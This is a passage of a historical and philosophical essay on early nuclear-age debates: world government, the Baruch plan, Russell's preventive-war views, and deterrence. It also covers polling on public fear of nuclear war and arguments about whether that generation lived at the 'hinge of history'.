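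By 1947 Einstein no longer thought world government should wait for Soviet agreement. In *Atomic War or Peace*, he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, forming a partial world government without it. This government would keep no military secrets, admit Soviet observers to every session and impose no penalty on countries that stayed out. Its troops would serve away from home in mixed formations, as the regiments of Austria-Hungary had done. Members could not secede, and he conceded that this carried a risk of civil war. He also saw "great peril" in starting without the Soviet Union, since the new body might look like an alliance against it. Western countries formed a military alliance, NATO, in 1949.

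### The American plan and the Soviet reply

Governments discussed something narrower than Einstein's world state. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, to work out how international control of atomic energy might operate. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) began from the premises that there was no military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly.

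The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspectors would fail. Uranium plants can make fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions while its government obstructed them. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made bomb material. Nations would keep research and other work that could not easily lead to a weapon. Detection would then be much simpler, because any government that mined uranium itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

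The consultants allowed for the possibility that a government would disobey. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so a state that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead. Other countries would see the seizure and have plants of their own to use in response.

The transition was harder to design. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, starting with what other governments needed to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first release might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Information about building the bomb would come last. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the plan did not say when.

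President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He kept the development authority but added "condign punishments" for violators. No country could use a veto to escape them, although the United Nations Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action. Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the clause barring vetoes "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson also thought the clause was a mistake. A great power that defied the authority could be punished only by war, and the other powers would have to decide for themselves whether to fight, whatever the treaty said about vetoes.

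Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and controls would follow later. On 24 July he told a closed meeting that Moscow would not accept the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the United States could count on the majority.

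Each side wanted the other to bear the risk of the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had no prospect of being adopted. Token debate went on for years. Szilard described the delegates in *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?* (1950) as still "playing their gramophone records".

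Einstein blamed both governments. He thought the Americans had fed Soviet fears by refusing to promise not to use the bomb first, and that the Soviet leaders would resist any supranational authority because they feared for their social system. Soviet documents support the second point. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan would therefore probably have failed even without Baruch's veto clause.

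### Russell's ultimatum

Russell proposed to answer Soviet refusal by threatening war while only the West had the bomb. In a speech in December 1947, he imagined an alliance strong enough to tell Russia that it could join on the alliance's terms or "we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, he thought "the world might survive" a war fought soon and emerge with a single government.

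Scholars disagree about how warlike Russell's position was. The philosopher Douglas Lackey called a Russell article of October 1945 a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war, and the political theorist Alan Ryan wrote that Russell's advocacy always included the probability of war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, defends him by separating three positions: wanting to attack at once, wanting to threaten an attack while expecting the Russians to yield, and wanting to threaten one while expecting them to refuse. Perkins finds that Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947 and never held the first. In a letter of September 1945, Russell described an American war on Russia as the one thing that could save the world, but said he "should not dream of advocating" it.

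The record for 1948 is worse for Russell. In March, after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, he still favoured threatening Russia with war but did not say whether he thought the threat would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he recommended the threat anyway. Perkins calls this letter "harsh and morally offensive". In November, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School, Russell clearly preferred a war before Russia had the bomb to either a later war or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Perkins reads the answer as a comparison rather than a recommendation, and points out that Russell had recommended stronger Western defences in the talk.

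Russell's later statements made the dispute harder to settle. In 1953 he said Communists had invented the story that he had supported preventive war. After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said he had forgotten ever holding such views, although in 1951 he had publicly admitted that he once hoped threats would work. Perkins suspects that he admitted to the milder position to draw attention away from the letter. In a 1959 interview Russell said he did not repent, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

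That remark shows the limit of Perkins's defence. Whether Russell expected the Russians to yield matters for judging his character, but his argument hardly depended on it. Let q be the chance that they refuse an ultimatum and E the harm of an early war. Let r be the chance of a later war if the West makes no threat, and L the harm of that war. If preventing war is all that counts, the threat is the better choice when

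q × E < r × L

Russell thought that without world government r was close to 1, and that L was far greater than E because both sides would have bombs. Given those estimates, the ultimatum is the better choice even if it is certain to be refused, which may be why he could still recommend it in May 1948. But the argument depends on the estimates. The American stockpile of 1946 was too small for the short and certain victory he assumed, and Lackey faults him for this error. The argument also required r to be high, and his estimate of r was a guess.

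### Deterrence as a third option

Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, accepted the first two premises and rejected the fifth. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited, he argued that because neither side could defend itself, an attacker who expected to lose his own cities within hours or days of destroying his enemy's would gain nothing. Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and now had to be to avert them. The first step was to guarantee that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack, by keeping its retaliatory force away from the cities and able to fight on without them. Retaliation did not have to be certain, so long as the attacker thought it likely enough. The number of bombs would also matter less than the number of weapons had before, because if 2,000 bombs were enough to ruin a country, an enemy with 6,000 would not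 be much better off.

A year earlier, Franck and his colleagues had doubted that the threat of retaliation would prevent an attack. They thought that a country afraid of being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first, and that it could hide bombs in American cities and set them all off at once. Baruch told the United Nations that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. But Franck's report contained a counterexample, the large stocks of poison gas that the United States held throughout the war and did not use.

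Brodie's argument answered only part of Franck's objection. In the 1950s American bombers sat on a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1959 that the balance was much more delicate than most people assumed. Missile submarines, which were very hard to find, eased the problem from 1960. They did nothing to prevent accidents or misjudgement, so Russell's argument about small monthly risks still applied. Deterrence could still be worth having if people used the time it provided to build something safer.

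Einstein considered deterrence and world government compatible. In 1947 he wanted the United States to keep making bombs, solely to deter an atomic attack, until a supranational authority could take over.

### Niebuhr's objection

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr disputed the fifth premise on different grounds. In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949, he complained that advocates of world government assumed it was possible because world order was desirable. He argued that people obey a government mainly because they already belong to a community, which neither a constitution nor a police force can create. He thought the world had a few of the necessary ties, such as trade and some shared moral feeling, but that fear of mutual destruction added little to them. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community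 because they feared each other.

World federalists replied that the American constitution of 1787 had turned thirteen quarrelling states into a nation. Niebuhr answered that the states had already fought a war together and that the constitution perfected an existing union. Einstein's 1947 proposal contains a better reply. He wanted to limit the new authority to security as far as possible, with the election of delegates by secret ballot as the only democratic test, so members would need much less in common than citizens of a nation do. The development authority would have required even less, and its designers hoped that nations would develop habits of cooperation by running it together.

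A world government whose citizens felt little shared loyalty would have to rely more on force, and an authority strong enough to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. Einstein had admitted the dangers of tyranny and civil war. The case for world government therefore had to weigh those dangers against the danger of war without it. Most of its supporters considered only the danger of war, which they treated as certain without a world government.

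### What became of the premises

Events confirmed the first premise within four years and have largely confirmed the second. In *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues* (1949), the physicist Philip Morrison, who had written the opening chapter of *One World or None*, looked back on the book after three years and called the new period "a sadder time, and perhaps a wiser one". The contributors' political expectations had held up less well than their physics. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2007, Ivan Oelrich observed that none of them foresaw a world divided between two blocs. They had pictured a world of several wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances, where deterrence would be much less reliable than it seems to have been during the Cold War.

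The third premise includes no date, so no number of peaceful years can refute it. Sovereign states have fought many wars since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war with each other, so the claim that one was bound to come soon was wrong.

The fourth premise is false if it covers every war that involves a nuclear power. The United States fought China in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using its atomic bombs. Nuclear powers have also clashed with each other without using these weapons, China and the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan in Kashmir in 1999. Einstein and Russell feared an unlimited war between nuclear powers, which has never happened.

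The fifth premise was mistaken as a claim about the following decades. The world has gone more than eighty years without a world government or a nuclear war, whatever the reason war was avoided. It is unclear whether this can continue for several centuries. It is also unclear whether a world government would have kept the peace, since nobody has created one. Einstein made a narrower argument in an open letter to the United Nations in October 1947, reprinted in the New Zealand magazine Mahurangi. He wrote that nations would give only "lip service" to treaties while they saw atomic arms as vital to their security. Later treaties limited those arms and banned some tests, so he was too pessimistic about what sovereign states could agree on. But no state with a large arsenal has handed it to an international authority.

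The sixth premise was partly right. The chance of putting the whole industry under international ownership was probably never good, and it became much worse once there were two arsenals to give up. But the failure to do so did not lead to the early war that Einstein and Russell expected.

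## How public fear of nuclear war rose and faded

In March 1951, while American troops were fighting Chinese troops in Korea, 76 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup said another world war was likely within five years. By August 1959 only 19 per cent said so. These figures do not measure fear, since many people who expected a war did not worry much about it. Most of those who did worry never joined a protest.

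### Expecting a war

*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints Gallup's results from 1950 to 1965. Gallup usually asked whether "we are likely to get into another world war in the next 5 years", though the wording differed slightly in several of the earlier polls. People with no opinion make up the rest of each row.

| Poll | Likely | Not likely | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
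| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | Chinese entry into the Korean War |
| December 1954 | 50% | 31% | Bravo test in March |
| November 1957 | 34% | 43% | Sputnik in October |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | Plans for Khrushchev to visit the United States |
| July 1960 | 47% | 39% | Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | Building of the Berlin Wall |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | Cuban crisis six months earlier |
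| June 1965 | 34% | 53% | American ground troops in Vietnam |

Expectations of war rose with confrontations between governments but barely changed with new weapons. The share expecting a war was 56 per cent in October 1953, five months before the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, and slightly lower nine months after it. It was 35 per cent in April 1957 and almost the same that November, after the Soviet missile test and Sputnik. But it more than doubled in the eleven months to July 1960, which Smith attributes partly to the U-2 incident.

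Gallup asked about a world war, which people did not always take to mean a nuclear war. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites a 1983 review of polls by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn, who found that since 1946, between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans had believed any major war would be nuclear.

People also did not always expect a nuclear war to kill them. According to Fiske, only about 40 per cent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70 per cent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent thought the American military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Many of those who expected a war in 1951 must therefore have expected to survive it. They agreed with Einstein and Russell that war was coming but disagreed about how destructive it would be.

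### Knowing about the bomb and worrying about it

Books, sermons and magazines from the first years after Hiroshima suggest a time of intense fear. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) describes these years as the first of three surges of commentary and activism about the bomb. Among his father's papers, he found a 1946 pamphlet from Einstein's Emergency Committee. His father, a businessman with little interest in politics, had underlined passages in it.

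Surveys from the summer of 1946 suggest that the public was calmer. Researchers interviewed Americans in June and August, before and after two bomb tests at Bikini, and Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ninety-eight per cent had heard of the atomic bomb, and almost everyone stressed how destructive it was. The interviewers asked how worried people in the country were, and added, "How about yourself?" Half said they themselves were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

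Only one in seven of the unworried said that the bomb was no threat to the country, for example because the United States would find a defence or because nobody would use it. Most gave reasons that could apply to any distant problem, such as having no control over it or being too busy. One person knew that the bomb could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it". Eberhart found that the unworried were only slightly more optimistic than the worried about how soon other countries would have the bomb.

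More information might not have changed this. The atomic scientists had largely convinced the public that the American monopoly would be short. Only 7 per cent thought other countries would need at least ten years to build a bomb or would never succeed. But many people who expected other countries to have the bomb soon also wanted to keep it secret from the United Nations, without noticing that the secret would soon be worth little. More than a third believed that the United States would develop a defence before anyone else could build a bomb. Public interest in the subject was also limited. In a June 1948 survey reprinted in Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), 83 per cent took a great deal of interest in news about the cost of living, compared with 44 per cent for news about control of the atomic bomb.

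The historian Spencer Weart argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that much of the imagery around the bomb was older than the bomb. Stories about mad scientists and rays that could destroy cities had circulated since the discovery of radioactivity. If he is right, films and novels are weak evidence of how people judged the actual weapons. Officials in the Eisenhower administration feared that the film *On the Beach*, which ends with the last survivors of a nuclear war dying in Australia, would make people feel hopeless and weaken civil defence. The share of Americans who expected a world war was 31 per cent in October 1959, two months before the film opened, and 34 per cent in May 1960.

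### Fallout, marches and shelters

After the Bravo test, people had a reason to fear the bomb even if war never came. Tests released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that settled on pastures and passed through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth. Boyer thinks alarm about this contamination, organised by activists, played a crucial part in the pressure for a test ban.

Graham, a political scientist, doubts that the public was so alarmed. He reviewed 42 national polls on testing and found only one in which a majority opposed American tests in the atmosphere. That poll was taken during the mutual pause in testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. By 1961 most Americans wanted their country to resume testing, even before the Soviet Union did. The public also strongly supported a negotiated ban that would bind both sides. This fits Boyer's report that,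 in late 1959, 77 per cent wanted the mutual pause to continue. Fallout evidently worried many people, but few would accept a Soviet lead to end it. Graham concludes that campaigners who stressed fallout misread the public and hid the support for a mutual ban.

The best-known American campaign was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which announced itself in a large advertisement in the *New York Times* in November 1957. Thousands of people attended its rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations. On 1 November 1961, about 50,000 women demonstrated in 60 American cities in a protest called Women Strike for Peace. The protest was large for its time, though fewer than one American in 3,000 took part.

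Protest went further in some other countries. Japanese campaigners collected an estimated 35 million signatures against nuclear weapons after Bravo's fallout reached the fishing boat. In Britain, several thousand people marched from London to the Aldermaston weapons laboratory at Easter 1958, and later marches drew tens of thousands. Danes held demonstrations in 45 towns in 1963 to mark the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, according to Bunk, a website on American history.

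The American government also spread fear, though it meant to prepare people. Schools held air-raid drills, and officials tested sirens and evacuation plans. During the Berlin crisis in July 1961, Kennedy warned on television of nuclear war and asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, less than a hundredth of what Kahn had proposed. So many frightened people asked for advice that the administration hurriedly wrote a booklet and distributed 35 million copies through schools, post offices and newspapers.

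The interest in shelters did not last. In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago showed a national sample a list of eight issues. Twenty-four per cent called the danger of a world war the most important, second only to communism in the United States. Fewer than 2 per cent chose fallout shelters, and 41 per cent called them the least important issue on the list.

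### The week of the Cuban crisis

Public fear probably peaked in the last week of October 1962, but Smith found no national poll that could confirm this. Most accounts describe near panic. A student at the University of Michigan recalled feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless", and one father moved his child's bed into the parents' room because it might be their last night alive.

The best survey evidence comes from two small communities in Illinois. NORC interviewed people there in the spring and questioned 547 of them again between 27 October and 4 November. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from just over a quarter to 65 per cent. But only 11.5 per cent had changed anything they did because of the Cuban missile crisis, and only 4 per cent had done anything to improve their safety. Thirty-five per cent said they were very worried and most other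 people were too. The share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 per cent, and slightly more people called themselves very happy than in the spring.

Smith concludes that the public did not panic. His evidence supports this for the two communities, but that evidence may understate the fear at the worst moment. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on the second day of interviewing, so most people probably already knew the outcome when they answered. Small towns in Illinois were also less obvious targets than New York or Washington.

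Even mild fear could influence what people wanted their government to do. In September 1962, before Americans knew about the missiles, 51 per cent thought that sending troops to overthrow Fidel Castro would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Only 19 per cent of them supported an invasion, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought such a war unlikely.

### Why the protest stopped

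The antinuclear movement collapsed within months of the test ban. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but the group disbanded in spring 1964 after only 25 came to one. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long". In 1976 Norman Cousins, one of SANE's first chairmen, complained that hardly anyone still called nuclear stockpiles the world's main problem.

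Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), describes the years from 1963 to the late 1970s as a long period of public passivity. He links its start to the 1963 test ban treaty, which moved American and Soviet tests underground and seemed to promise further agreements. The timing fits the decline of activism well. The campaign had concentrated on testing, and the treaty stopped the fallout from American and Soviet tests, which had been contaminating people's milk.

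The expectation of war fell before the treaty was signed, so the treaty cannot explain the drop. By April 1963, four months before the signing, only 24 per cent expected a world war within five years and only 5 per cent within one year. Smith attributes the drop to the outcome of the Cuban crisis. Expectations then rose again while the movement stayed quiet. In June 1965, 34 per cent expected a war within five years, and in March 1966, 21 per cent expected one within a year. The decline after 1963 was mainly in protest and public discussion.

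Other issues also displaced the bomb, but Vietnam came too late to start the decline. The Student Peace Union disbanded about a year before American combat units landed there. Public attention had already shifted by then, judging by Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem. International affairs accounted for 72 per cent of the answers in November 1962 and 20 per cent in June 1964, when Congress was debating the Civil Rights Act. By 1965 the share was usually above 50 per cent again, but people were now thinking of Vietnam. Displacement therefore does more to explain why the movement failed to recover than why it collapsed.

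A third explanation is that people grew used to the bomb. They may well get used to weapons that stay in the background, but fear still returned with new confrontations. Expectations of war rose and fell several times between 1951 and 1965, whereas fear should have declined steadily as the years passed without a war if habit were the main cause. Half the public had also said as early as 1946 that they were not worried at all.

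Public fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and President Ronald Reagan expanded American forces. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, twenty times as many as had joined Women Strike for Peace. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans thought the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with the one from 1961, because the question covered a longer period and was worded differently. The study also found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save money in 1990. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that fear can affect private decisions even in people who never protest.

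### What fear is evidence of

Public fear of nuclear war did not track the size of the arsenals. The American stockpile grew more than ninetyfold between 1950 and 1963, yet the share of people expecting a world war fell by two thirds over roughly the same years. Protest against nuclear weapons was weakest in the late 1960s and 1970s, while the world's stockpile kept growing.

The public may still have been right. The size of an arsenal mainly determines how destructive a war would be, while Gallup asked how likely one was. A person could reasonably think that war had become less likely but more destructive. People also grew more pessimistic about surviving a war, which suggests that many noticed the change in the weapons.

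But people were poor at anticipating danger even when asked how likely war was. Gallup also asked, "Would you say there is much danger of world war or not much danger?" The share answering "much danger" fell from 59 per cent in July 1954 to 49 per cent in June 1961 and 37 per cent in early June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis began. The answers followed how prominent the threat was in people's minds, which governments and newspapers largely determined.

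Concern has risen again, although the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it did in the mid-1980s. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) put the total at about 12,300 warheads in 2025, less than a fifth of the mid-1980s number. They write that the perceived risk stayed lower for decades after the Cold War and rose substantially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their source is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, so the statement may reflect expert opinion more than public feeling. Kause and colleagues found 256 studies of people's responses since the end of the Cold War, but the research is so scattered that present fears are hard to compare with those of 1951 or 1961.

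The polls fit all three readings of the early nuclear age. Those who consider it a false alarm can point out that three quarters of Americans wrongly expected a world war by 1956. Those who think humanity survived a turning point can see the fall in expectations of war after the Cuban missile crisis as a sensible response to a danger that had passed. Those who think the risk continues can say that people merely stopped paying attention. The polls cannot settle which reading is right because respondents knew too little about how close war had come. Russell had publicised a few false radar warnings in 1961, but Boyer notes that reports of other accidents and miscalculations did not reach the public until the early 1990s.

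## What it would take for that generation to have been decisive

A generation can be decisive without knowing it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no way to find this out. He calls such a moment "pivotal", because much depends on it, but not influential, because nobody could use the chance. Einstein and Russell claimed that their time was both. A large arsenal or a narrow escape is evidence that much was at stake, but not that anyone knew how to reduce the danger.

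### What makes a time decisive

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. By 2011 he was calling the present "the hinge of history" and predicting that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. After that, he thought, people could spread to other planets, where no single disaster would reach them all. MacAskill, who collected these remarks, notes that Parfit hardly argued for them. They also support Russell less than they seem to, because Parfit set no starting date and said in a 2015 talk that nuclear war was probably not one of the ways in which human history might soon end. His simplest example of such a way was a very large asteroid. Someone who agrees with Parfit can think that Einstein and Russell lived close to the hinge of history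 but were wrong about what made it dangerous.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1994 he pictured many planets on which intelligent life discovers science, quickly builds world-altering devices, and then either limits their use or dies out. The danger is temporary in this picture, because a civilisation that survives it is much safer afterwards. Sagan gives no dates or length for the period there. For the early nuclear age to have been a turning point that humanity survived, there must have been a similar lasting fall in risk after the early 1960s.

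Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. He dates the start of this period to 16 July 1945, the day of the Trinity test, as Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, reports in a review. Ord compares the risks people create with natural ones such as asteroids, and he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the atomic bomb first pushed the human risks above the natural ones. He infers the natural risk from the age of the species, which is about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were r per century, the chance of lasting that long would be

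(1 − r)^2,000

If the natural risk of extinction were one in a thousand per century, humanity would have had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving 2,000 centuries. At one in a hundred, the chance would have been about two in a billion. In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, Ord concludes that the natural risk must be below about one in a thousand per century.

Natural risk is so low that even a small chance of a war that killed everyone would be enough to cross Ord's line. July 1945 still looks early for the start of that danger, because the first arsenal was far too small to kill everyone. The date better marks the invention that led to it. Ord also thinks the risks have only increased since then, so by his account the years from 1945 to 1963 began the most dangerous period in history but were not the worst part of it.

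MacAskill instead measures how much expected good a unit of resources would do if someone spent it directly at a given time rather than investing it. (Expected good is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.) An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), presents this as a choice between two periods. The more influential period is the one in which someone who cares mostly about the long-run future would choose to give an extra unit of resources to a like-minded person.

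Because influence is measured per unit, a period can matter a great deal overall and still score low. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth overall, but MacAskill points out that one person might have done more in the seventeenth, when the world had a fifth as many people. A period can also score high even if nobody acts on the opportunity. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have steered him away from politics, would have been highly influential even if they never tried.

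MacAskill's list of past candidates includes the Cold War and the creation of the United Nations and similar bodies after the Second World War. He chose the Cold War because it affected how far liberalism or communism would spread, whereas Einstein and Russell thought the period decisive for a different reason. He adds that in almost every case, people at the time knew too little to recognise their position or use it.

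A generation could also be decisive by setting up something that lasts. Most discussion of this kind of lock-in concerns artificial intelligence, but MacAskill's examples of possible future turning points include a world government whose constitution persists indefinitely. If Einstein and Russell had got the world government they wanted, and it had perpetuated itself as Russell expected, their generation might have fixed the long-run future, for better or worse, even if nobody had ever used another bomb.

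### The argument from priors

MacAskill doubts that any particular generation, including his own, is the most influential one. His main argument starts with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. He sets this prior at one divided by the number of times that could have been the most influential. In the 2019 version, he supposes that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, which gives an expected million centuries and a prior of one in a million for each. He raises the prior to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that span, since late centuries have less future left to influence.

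Evidence then multiplies the odds by a number called the Bayes factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

People at the most influential time would presumably see signs of it, so MacAskill sets the first probability at about 1. People at other times might see such signs too. He sets that probability at 0.01, as if one century in the past hundred had looked like the turning point to those living in it. The Bayes factor is then 100, and the posterior odds are

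1/99,999 × 100 ≈ 1/1,000

A claim that started with a probability of 1 in 100,000 ends at about 1 in 1,000. Raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10,000, whereas a barely significant result in a randomised trial has a Bayes factor of about 3. MacAskill's final figure is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, because he also gives weight to some unusual features of the present, such as that economic growth is fast and that everyone lives on one planet. Both were already true in 1955.

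He thinks the 0.01 is generous to the claim, since people during the Reformation or either world war could easily have believed they were at the turning point. In ancient China, the statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unite the country was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". If five of the past hundred centuries seemed like the turning point to the people living in them, the Bayes factor falls to 20 and the final probability to about 1 in 5,000.

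On this argument, Einstein's and Russell's sense of living at the decisive time is weak evidence, because people often feel this about their own time. But their grounds were better than Li Si's, since by 1954 Russell could point to the physical evidence of fallout. A fair comparison would be with other generations that had such evidence, but there have been too few to estimate how often they are wrong.

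Replying to MacAskill's 2019 post, Ord objects to the prior itself. He argues that the probability should fall with time instead of being spread evenly, because some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next. After 2,000 centuries, that is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the prior to about 5 per cent. (A variant of the rule that he likes better halves both figures.) If the same Bayes factor of 100 applied, a prior of 1 in 2,000 would become about 5 per cent and a prior of 5 per cent would become 84 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the choice of prior.

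MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives impossible totals for his question. If only three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, yet the rule gives the three of them a combined probability of

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

Ord answered that he would use the rule mainly for events that make later ones impossible. He was in effect discussing the claim that something irreversible happens in a given century, while MacAskill was discussing the claim that one time is a better place to put resources than any other. Einstein and Russell warned of the kind of event Ord has in mind. MacAskill's prior counts only against the stronger claim that no other generation would matter as much as theirs.

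In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) disagrees with MacAskill and argues that, if humanity has a vast future, the surprising thing is being alive as early as 1945 or 2020. Once people accept that they are early, it is not so strange for their time to be decisive, because all of humanity still lives on one planet and technology that can destroy everyone may well arrive before technology that can protect them.

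### Averaging over possible futures

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen points out that MacAskill's 2020 paper tests a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill asks whether people now alive are among the most influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live, which assumes that humanity will last a very long time. Parfit called the time decisive because humanity might not last. If people knew that MacAskill's version was true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction.

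Mogensen repairs the argument by claiming only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for early extinction. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If N is known, a randomly placed person has a 1/N chance of being among the million most influential. If N is unknown, the correct prior is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, written E(1/N). This can differ greatly from 1/E(N), which is the result of averaging N first and then dividing.

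Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last, and that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow them. N is then either 7,700 or about 10^18, and

1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10^18) ≈ 10^−18

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

The vast future accounts for almost all of the average of N, while the short future accounts for almost all of the average of 1/N. So the correct prior, the average of 1/N, is more than ten trillion times as large as the tempting one, which is 1 divided by the average of N.

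The same calculation for the 3.1 billion people of 1962 gives 1 in 31,000. This is still tiny because it is about individuals, and most of those 3.1 billion people could not have been among the million most influential even if nobody had come after them. The decisive-generation claim is about a whole generation, so N should count generations. If the generation of 1962 had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, then N had a 10 per cent chance of being 1, and E(1/N) was at least 10 per cent.

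This is only a reason to consider Einstein and Russell's claim, not proof that they were right. The calculation assumes the 10 per cent figure for how dangerous the time was, so it cannot support that figure. But showing that the danger was small would take evidence about the weapons and the chance of war, not merely a count of the generations that might have followed.

### Whether later people are better placed

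MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential as their knowledge has grown. He would prefer an educated European of 1600 to have passed resources on to the present instead of trying to improve the long-run future directly, because such a person believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and thought slavery natural. If knowledge keeps growing, later people will be more influential still. MacAskill admits that the comparison is less clear-cut for 1920 or 1970, though he thinks it holds for them too. One of his examples is nuclear winter, a severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. Scientists developed the idea only in the 1980s, so anyone trying to prevent extinction in 1955 had an incomplete account of how a nuclear war might cause it.

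But people who know less may have better opportunities. Carl Shulman, a researcher who influenced MacAskill's thinking on the subject, finds it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than today for one more person to reduce long-run risk directly. The relevant fields were less crowded, so a newcomer could have helped to found one instead of adding slightly to it. Shulman also doubts that people were so ignorant, since many of the scientists who feared the bomb also feared germ warfare. His argument is stronger for dangers that few people were studying than for nuclear disarmament, which thousands of scientists already supported by 1958. It also concerns the value of one extra person, so it can be true even if less was at stake in 1960 than now.

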